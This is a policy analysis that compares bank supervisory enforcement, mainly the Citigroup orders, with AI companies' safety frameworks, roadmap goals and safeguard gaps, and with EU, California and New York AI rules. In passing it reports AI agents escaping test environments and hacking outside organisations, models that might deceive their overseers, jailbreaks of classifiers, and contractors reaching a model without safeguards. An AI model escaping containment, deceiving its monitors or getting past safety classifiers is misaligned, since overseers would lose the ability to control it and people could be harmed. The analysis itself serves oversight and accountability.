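
The appendix told the OCC to consider further action but did not require any particular penalty. That left room for judgment in cases where there were reasonable objections to applying it. A bank that was doing the work well could have met one of the definitions, because replacing a global bank's computer systems can easily take more than three years. A bank might also have several orders about unrelated faults. The new manual gives examiners the same discretion but puts less pressure on them to use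 it.

### Citigroup

The Citigroup case shows how cautiously supervisors can escalate, even against a bank that has broken an order. On 7 October 2020 the OCC fined Citigroup's national bank, Citibank, $400 million for what it called a long-standing failure to establish effective risk management, data governance and internal controls. The data problems were basic, because a bank that can't combine accurate figures from its many systems can't be sure how much risk it is taking or whether its reports to regulators are right.

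The OCC also issued a cease-and-desist order that required a broad programme of repairs. Citibank needed the agency's agreement before any significant acquisition, and the OCC reserved the right to add business restrictions, or to require changes to senior management and the board, if the bank didn't make timely and sufficient progress. On the same day, the Federal Reserve issued its own order against the parent company, Citigroup, but did not fine it. The Federal Reserve said Citigroup had not adequately corrected faults that supervisors had identified earlier, including some covered by orders from 2013 and 2015.

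Jane Fraser became chief executive in March 2021 and made the repairs a priority. The company also decided to leave consumer banking in 14 countries, which gave it fewer systems to fix. But on 10 July 2024 both regulators fined it again for breaking the 2020 orders, the Federal Reserve $60.6 million and the OCC $75 million. Hsu acknowledged "meaningful progress overall" but said "certain persistent weaknesses" remained, particularly in data. Fraser accepted the bank had not moved quickly enough on data quality.

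The Federal Reserve also faulted Citigroup for failing to put compensating controls in place, meaning interim measures to manage the risk. A company that is years away from replacing its systems can still have staff check the most important figures by hand. The lack of such checks is harder to excuse than the delay in replacing the systems, because the checks don't take years to build.

When the OCC fined Citibank, it also amended the 2020 order to require a "resource review plan" showing that the bank was devoting enough people and money to meet the order on time. This was a sensible response to a bank that kept falling behind, and it gave examiners something to check before the next deadline. Its weakness is that a bank can spend heavily on a repair and still get it wrong.

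The two fines came to $135.6 million, or about five days of Citigroup's 2023 profit of $9.2 billion. The company could probably have saved more than that by delaying the work. Under the OCC's policy at the time, failing to carry out a formal order in a timely manner counted as a persistent weakness, so the agency could have limited the bank's growth. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the OCC to do so that summer, but it didn't. Wells Fargo lost billions of dollars a year under its asset cap. A growth limit might have made Citigroup finish sooner, although the company was already shrinking parts of its business, and money alone couldn't have sped up all the repairs.

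In December 2025 the OCC withdrew the 2024 amendment, and with it the requirement for a resource plan. It left the 2020 order in place, more than five years after Citibank had agreed to it, and the withdrawal didn't cover the Federal Reserve's separate order. The withdrawal may mean that Citibank had shown it was spending enough. But the OCC was also reducing its demands on banks in general at the time, so an outsider can't treat the withdrawal as proof that the data problems were fixed.

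## What AI companies promised and what they had in place

The OCC could fine Citibank for slow repairs because the bank had broken a formal order. AI companies mostly write their own safety rules, judge whether they have followed them, and can change them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has left the fullest record of what happens to such promises. It published the first safety framework in 2023 and keeps old versions of its framework online.

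### From required safeguards to public goals

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, resembled the rules for starting up a nuclear plant. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required, known as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

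In 2023, the promise had an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still thought the commitment to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

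With the second version, Anthropic published a list of its shortfalls in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to give the safety margin mentioned in the policy. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed work, and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Both changes may have been sensible, but they meant that a company that fully complied in 2025 might not have met the 2023 standard.

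In another change, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. The company argued that the danger at this level comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but a bank examiner would be suspicious of a bank that narrowed a requirement in the month it fell due.

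Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. These include access controls, security measures and classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous content in conversations. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to adopting them alone. One is security roughly equal to RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic moved its plans for better safeguards into a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress".

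Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this structure and also contains two conditional promises to delay a highly capable model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has contained that risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, so these promises may rarely bind it. It can still pause for other reasons, as it did in November when it held back new models from general release, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

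### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, even if this did not reduce the total risk from all developers.

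Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a more detailed defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of such policies. The first aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and he thinks this succeeded with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Engineers had to build classifiers into live products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same classifiers. The public commitment gave these busy people a reason to cooperate.

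The next level was much harder. Anthropic would have needed protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get it without pausing, possibly for years. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline didn't arrive. Declaring that a model had crossed the line would also have meant a pause, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but wanted to remove the temptation.

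Karnofsky also argues that a company may lose the ability to prove a model safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a period might persuade nobody and only help its rivals.

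The point about distorted judgment is the most persuasive. Bank supervisors know the problem, which is partly why the Federal Reserve goes easier on banks that report their own faults and fix them promptly. But the pressure at Anthropic was so strong because the company was judging its own models. Having an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold would have reduced the temptation without giving up the requirement.

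The temptation seems to have outlasted the pause commitment. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" threat actors to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company said that its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says the new wording better fits the danger that concerns it. Still, a company that changes a threshold when its product is close to meeting it should expect questions, even if crossing the threshold no longer has serious consequences.

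Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, makes this objection more generally. Companies were supposed to agree in advance what they would do if a model became dangerous, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons why the rule shouldn't count. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may relax a rule on good evidence, but wants much stronger evidence when a pending event has prompted the change. On this view, a company should sometimes follow a rule it has come to think is foolish and accept the consequences. Karnofsky would judge each change on its merits, without presuming against loosening. That is reasonable for someone inside the company who can see the evidence, but outsiders usually can't, so they have more reason to hold a company to its old wording.

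Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, and they worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return. They noted that Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors didn't match it, but now starts from a lower one that it will raise if they do. They became more positive after studying the details, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest statement to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also suggested commitments that it could still easily make, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

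Embarrassment is now most of the pressure on staff to meet the goals. Karnofsky expects that a missed goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. Short and Toffel's study of industrial facilities, described earlier, gives this some support, since facilities kept their commitments more often when they had made them without an explicit threat. But facilities also kept them more often when regulators were watching closely.

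### What version 3.4 counts as in place

Each of Anthropic's risk reports lists the safeguards in place on its coverage date separately from plans. That date can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in version 3.4 so that staff would not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice. The report must also discuss how effective the existing safeguards are. It may mention events after the coverage date, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that that information is complete.

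This is close to the year-end rule that auditors apply to financial controls. A reader of the August report knows that its list of safeguards refers to 15 July, and that a safeguard added on 1 August need not be on it. One disadvantage is that the information is already a month old when readers get it. The next report may be six months away, although Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

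Another passage in the policy treats planned safeguards the same as existing ones. When a report describes safeguards that Anthropic has in place "(or plan to implement shortly)", the company promises either to act in line with the description or to report the difference, generally in a later risk report. This sensibly discourages the company from describing a safeguard and then quietly dropping it, but "shortly" has no time limit. If Anthropic described a new monitoring system in August and abandoned it in September, readers might not find out until the following February.

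A company can easily distinguish finished fixes from promised ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a statement about some of its training environments, Anthropic said that it had deployed a new classifier in them and restarted most of the training. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand, and others were waiting for a version of the classifier that the company planned to deploy "soon". A reader can tell which training was running, which was paused and which safeguard was still planned. "Soon" is as vague as "shortly", but it makes clear that the new version had not yet been deployed. Risk reports could make the same distinction by giving a status and a date for every safeguard.

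### The roadmap after eight months

Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026. The table shows their status as of 19 October, based on the change log kept by Anthropic (2026) and its archive of old wording, *Previous goals* (2026). The log contains no date changes for the three goals still open.

| Goal | Original date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; company decided in May not to set a follow-up goal |
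| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as complete on 2 April, with two projects |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as fulfilled on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly achieved |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
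| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its classifiers, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. The company built an automated system and compared its results with the outsiders' on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

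The evidence is limited because the comparison used only the biological classifiers, while the original goal also covered chemical weapons. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and judged the result, although it has promised to publish more detail. And the goal concerned a way of finding weaknesses. Anthropic has a much better one, but as with the vial company's lamp, it helps only if someone fixes the problems it reveals.

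The goals of the two security projects changed along the way. One was a study of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. In April the company set a deadline of 15 May for the first phase, an inventory of what it would need and an estimate of costs and timing. Ten days before that deadline, it postponed the phase to 30 September because it wanted the same staff to work on the broader list of security improvements. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next year or two.

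In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the study. It had built a prototype and tested how much the restrictions slowed people down, but it had not concentrated on physical security. The archive lists the goal as completed on 30 September. Calling it complete is defensible if the goal was only the inventory and estimate, since the prototype went beyond them, but generous if the goal was the secure environment the company had described, with guards and locks as well as isolated computers. A reviewer could have settled this in April by asking which parts had to exist by the deadline.

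Anthropic met the original date for the other project by building a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. During the work, it also began signing all internal traffic between models and their users, which has already caught one harmless fault.

The data-retention goal led to a report but no new target. Anthropic had said that after the report it would either set a further goal or announce that it wouldn't, so its decision in May not to set one kept that promise. The company says it has a major project under way to improve how it keeps data for some future models, and that its internal processes will move the work forward without a public date. That may be true, but the project has no public goal, and Karnofsky thinks the old policy got results mostly because everyone at the company knew its goals were public and had the leaders' support.

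The constitution goal is harder to grade because it combined several promises. Claude's constitution is the public document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic kept the constitution up to date and tested its models against it, using methods that examine a model's inner workings as well as its behaviour. It challenged its own arguments for the models' safety less thoroughly than it had intended. It also checked a sample of training data for conflicts with the constitution, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped routine checks. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsidered what kinds of alignment goals are useful. By the standard used for the AP1000's open issues, part of the goal was still unresolved at that point.

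Anthropic had loosened one part earlier. In February it promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Since July, the 90 days have started only when it deploys a model trained on the new version. The company called this a clarification, and a constitution is arguably only a draft until a model trained on it is deployed, but the change gives Anthropic more time.

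Two new policy goals replaced the old one. By 15 December 2026 Anthropic intends to publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027 it will either propose ways to control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. The company can't easily miss the second goal, because a short explanation would meet it.

The dates have held up fairly well for work that ends in a document or a prototype. The three goals still open require lasting changes to how the company runs, so there is no record yet on the hardest work. Anthropic says in its roadmap that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to have met most of its goals by then. The security list isn't due until the following July. On 10 November 2026, the company said in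 an amended securities filing that it had already met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Its plan for that threshold includes the internal monitoring goal, which was still open in October and isn't due until January. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have called for a pause if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, but now the company has to report any goal it misses.

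Anthropic chooses its own goals, decides when it has met them and can change their wording. Outsiders do review parts of its risk reports, as in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though Anthropic had the right to veto that review. Anthropic also publishes every old version of a goal with its date, so anyone can check its assessments as far as the redactions allow, whereas bank customers can't do this with a bank's findings.

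### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

A risk report is useful only if the company knows what it has in place. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had been wrong about one of its main safeguards. The classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these classifiers, to April 2026. In that time roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

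The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody saw the traffic in the usual reviews. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. The company thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those vendors before April.

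Anthropic then had a Claude model read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which contractors tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen exercises. They found a few conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may have missed subtle requests.

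In February, while the gap was open, Anthropic had published a risk report that rated the risk as very low. The company now says that it did not consider the contractor platforms in that report, and it has raised the February rating to low. The coverage-date rule would not have prevented the mistake, because staff sincerely believed that the classifiers were in place. In the earlier table's terms, the safeguard was partly deployed, but the company reported it as fully deployed. The reviewer's second step, writing down everything a measure has to cover, would have helped, because someone listing every route to Anthropic's models would have had to ask about the contractors.

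The gap also complicates the debate about binding commitments, because it began under the old policy, which still contained the commitment to pause. That policy allowed lighter protection for internal use and for trusted users, but it required access controls and monitoring instead. Unlogged traffic from loosely screened contractors doesn't seem to have met even that lighter standard. Karnofsky's best example of the old policy's success was the work on these same classifiers. He gave it in February 2026, two months before the gap closed. The commitment probably got the classifiers built, but it did much less to ensure that anyone checked where they were running. A vaguer goal is unlikely to have done better.

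The same platforms had a second problem, which Anthropic didn't know about until an outsider reported it in April. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models at the time, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

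Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. The Next Web reports that no rival has disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that the rivals have no such gaps or that they haven't looked. Ranking companies by the faults they admit would penalize whichever company looked hardest. But Anthropic says the discovery makes similar gaps more likely, so a reviewer has reason to discount its other claims about the safeguards it has in place until someone has tested them.

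A reviewer could send known dangerous requests through every route to a model, including those for contractors, partners and staff, and count how many the classifiers stop. This resembles the test suggested for the vial company, in which the inspector slips 50 known bad vials into the line. If the routes tested had included the contractor platforms, an afternoon of testing in June 2025 would have found the gap.

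### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI joined Anthropic and other developers in promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The table shows the main condition each of the first four companies set for releasing a dangerous model, and where its framework allowed it to do less.

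| Framework | Required before release | Room to do less |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A review of the argument that the risk is manageable | Google describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry |
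| Meta, February 2025 | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate" | For the most dangerous models, Meta promises security only as far as it is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | Passing scores on tests, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | xAI chooses the tests |

Companies revise these documents often. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so anyone holding a company to a particular sentence should check that it is still there.

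In these versions, all four companies required some safeguards before release, a kind of requirement that Anthropic removed in 2026. These requirements are looser than they look. The companies other than xAI used words such as "sufficiently" and "manageable", and each decided whether its own safeguards met them. xAI set numerical thresholds, which are easier to check, but one was too lenient to be much help because it allowed a model to be dishonest in almost half the cases on a standard test.

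Google DeepMind's framework applies extra measures when a model reaches a "critical capability level", for example when it could substantially help with a cyberattack. The 2025 version extended the framework's reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research. It was more tentative about models that might deceive the people overseeing them. Google proposed to monitor such a model's written reasoning, but said the measures it would need if monitoring stopped working were a subject for research. By the standards used earlier, those measures are a goal, and a reviewer should give them no credit as protection.

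In its best-known lapse, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them, and had described the first release as experimental, though that label didn't change the risks to people who used the model in those weeks. The dispute was over what counts as a release, which a framework should define in advance.

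Meta kept that promise by publishing its framework a week before the Paris summit. It said it would not release a model that reached the "high" risk level, and would limit access to a core research team until it had reduced the risk. At the "critical" level, it promised to stop development. These rules matter more for Meta than for most companies because it has released the weights of many models for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, Meta can't add a missing safeguard or take the model back, so every promised safeguard has to work on the day of release. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it described tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks but gave few results, so outsiders couldn't tell how close the models had come to the "high" level.

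xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published only a draft before the summit. The draft applied to unspecified future models, and the company said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the final framework on 20 August. In between, on 9 July, it released Grok 4, at the time its most capable model, without a public safety report. The report arrived with the framework six weeks later. Users therefore had the model before anyone outside the company could see which safeguards it had.

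xAI has also announced a safeguard that did not hold. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, the social network X announced new restrictions. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot some weeks later and found that it still produced such images. This kind of harm is different from the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover, but the lesson about announced fixes carries over. Mowshowitz mentions a remark by Musk that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If so, it is hard to say who would have had to notice that the restrictions weren't working.

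### OpenAI's record and its new stage reviews

OpenAI has kept some promises of the kind that Anthropic used to make. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent would help a novice make a biological weapon, but as a precaution it treated the agent as having reached the "high" level and switched on the safeguards for that level at launch. A rule about thresholds should work this way, with the company accepting the burden of safeguards while the evidence is still uncertain.

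OpenAI has also dropped one of its largest promises. In July 2023 it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. By then the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it. The promise covered four years but set no interim targets, so in the first year OpenAI could have answered any complaint by saying the computing power was still to come. A promise of 5% by the end of 2023 would have been more useful to the team and much easier to check.

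In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, that OpenAI had not put them in place, and that this also broke California law. OpenAI replied that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. OpenAI may have meant that, but a rule gives outsiders little protection if the company that wrote it unclearly also decides what it means. A reviewer should therefore use the stricter reading until the company changes the text.

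The 2025 framework also had a "critical" level, at which OpenAI would need safeguards during development as well as before release. The escape from a training environment in September 2026 showed why some models need safeguards during development. In its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

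These reviews resemble the nuclear approach more than OpenAI's earlier rules did. A model that fails the first review stays in research, where fewer people have access to it, much as an operator may bring equipment onto a site before it has permission to load fuel. OpenAI also reported measures already in place. Its most advanced training has no live internet access, its strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

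The 35-second limit is the easiest of these to verify. An evaluator inside the company could order a halt without warning and time it. A safety case takes longer to judge, and OpenAI decides whether its own is good enough, as BAE Systems and its customer did for the Nimrod. OpenAI could reduce doubt about its judgment by publishing the open items from each review, with the name of the person who accepted them and the deadline for closing them.

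## How AI laws and outside reviewers treat unfinished safeguards

Suppose an AI company releases a new model on 1 November. Its own tests show that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Classifiers block such help in its chat app, but not yet in the service it sells to other software firms. The company has said it will add them there by 31 January. Whether the release breaks a rule depends largely on what the company wrote in its safety framework and what it has told people about the classifiers.

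### What the EU Code requires before release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

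Each signatory writes a framework that sets risk tiers and describes the safeguards a model would need at each tier. It must then implement the framework. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for errors and for safeguards that fail. If it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must act before proceeding, for example by restricting the release or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risks.

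The example company therefore has to justify its release based on the classifiers it has in place on 1 November. If its framework requires classifiers on every route to a model of this tier, it has broken the Code. It could have complied by offering the model only in the chat app until January. If the framework doesn't require them everywhere, the company can argue that the risk is acceptable, perhaps because it vets its business customers. The company writes its own criteria, but it has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

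The most natural reading of the Code is that a planned safeguard earns no credit, though the Code doesn't state this outright. The more a company's argument relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company has to test it, including whether anyone has got around it or turned it off, and nobody can run that test on a classifier that the company hasn't installed.

The company normally has to give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must also describe all the safety and security measures the company has implemented, and the limitations of the safety measures. A separate part covers safeguards the company intends to add for future versions and more advanced models. The Code has no heading for an unfinished safeguard on the model the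 company is releasing now. The missing classifiers probably belong under limitations, where an official might miss them more easily than in a list of open items.

### Where the Code accepts a timetable

The Code gives companies extra time in several places:

- A framework may describe planned measures as well as existing ones.
- A company must review its framework at least once a year while it has a model on the market. If it finds that it has departed from the framework, or needs new measures to keep following it, and this creates a risk of future departures, it must make a remediation plan.
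- It may introduce security measures in stages as its models become more capable.
- It may send the model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay.
- A company can skip some of the work on a model that is as safe as an earlier one. If the earlier model turns out not to be a suitable comparison, the company has six months to find another or do the work.

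Under all of these provisions, the risks must still be acceptable before the company proceeds. The remediation plan most resembles a bank's plan for an MRA, but the Code doesn't let a company release a model just because it has such a plan. The staged security measures depend on what the model can do, so a company can't use them to postpone protection that its current model needs.

If a company submits its full report late, the interim version must contain its argument that the risks are acceptable, but not a description of the safeguards it has implemented. For about three weeks after a release, the AI Office may therefore have an argument that relies on classifiers without a full account of where they are running.

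Signatories and the AI Office also understand that information about future developments is "subject to change". If the example company tells the AI Office it will finish in January and then takes until June, changing the date may not break the Code. But the delay could undermine the company's argument that the risk is acceptable. If it does, the company has to update its report.

### Enforcement in late 2026

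The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

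According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about their practices. It may use its formal powers if these are not enough. This approach resembles the one Ayres and Braithwaite recommend and has the same weakness. If the AI Office agreed in a dialogue to wait until January for the example company's classifiers, outsiders might never find out.

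The AI Office moved to formal steps fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

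The models in that investigation got out of test environments, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests. The Code covers development as well as sale, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the Act doesn't cover tests, a company could leave safeguards out of its test environments without breaching it, even though a model that escapes from a test can do real damage.

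The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They can hardly inspect every route to every model, so they will have to rely heavily on model reports and outside testers.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for their most advanced models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors. The law covers the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than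 $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. If the example company's framework requires classifiers on every route before release, the company broke the law on 1 November by not following it. If the framework only requires the company to consider whether its safeguards are adequate, the company complied as long as it did so.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer follows its framework. The example company can't tell customers that its classifiers protect every route. A vaguer claim, such as "our classifiers block help with biological weapons", could also mislead, because it is true only of the chat app. A statement doesn't break the ban if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

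The good-faith exception doesn't apply to the duty to follow the framework. A company that sincerely but wrongly believes its classifiers are running everywhere might not be liable for saying so, but could still be liable for not running them everywhere. To use the exception, it would also have to show that its belief was reasonable, which may be difficult if nobody had tested the routes.

A large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to fulfil its framework when it deploys a model, but it doesn't have to list the safeguards it still lacks. Employees may be the most likely source of that information. The law protects staff responsible for such risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

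Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so three months without the classifiers might be one violation or many. A $1 million penalty might be less than the sales the example company would lose by waiting until January, and the company would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit.

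### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will not apply until 1 January 2027, so the November release can't breach it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have dealt with missing safeguards more directly. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own policy said. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's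 law. Her objection has some merit, since a developer can't easily tell in advance what a court will call unreasonable. But the changes removed the only rule in either state that could have made a release unlawful because the model was too dangerous.

The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's duties, including the ban on misleading statements and its good-faith exception. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A framework that promises "appropriate safeguards" without naming any could therefore comply in California but not in New York, although a court might read the two phrases in much the same way.

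New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act.

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its safeguards. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask developers for a dated list showing which safeguards are in place, partly deployed or only planned. This list would help a reviewer more than anything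 the act requires developers to publish.

Both state laws could also lose force if Congress passes a conflicting federal law. SB 53 expressly gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it.

### Can a company avoid these duties by setting goals?

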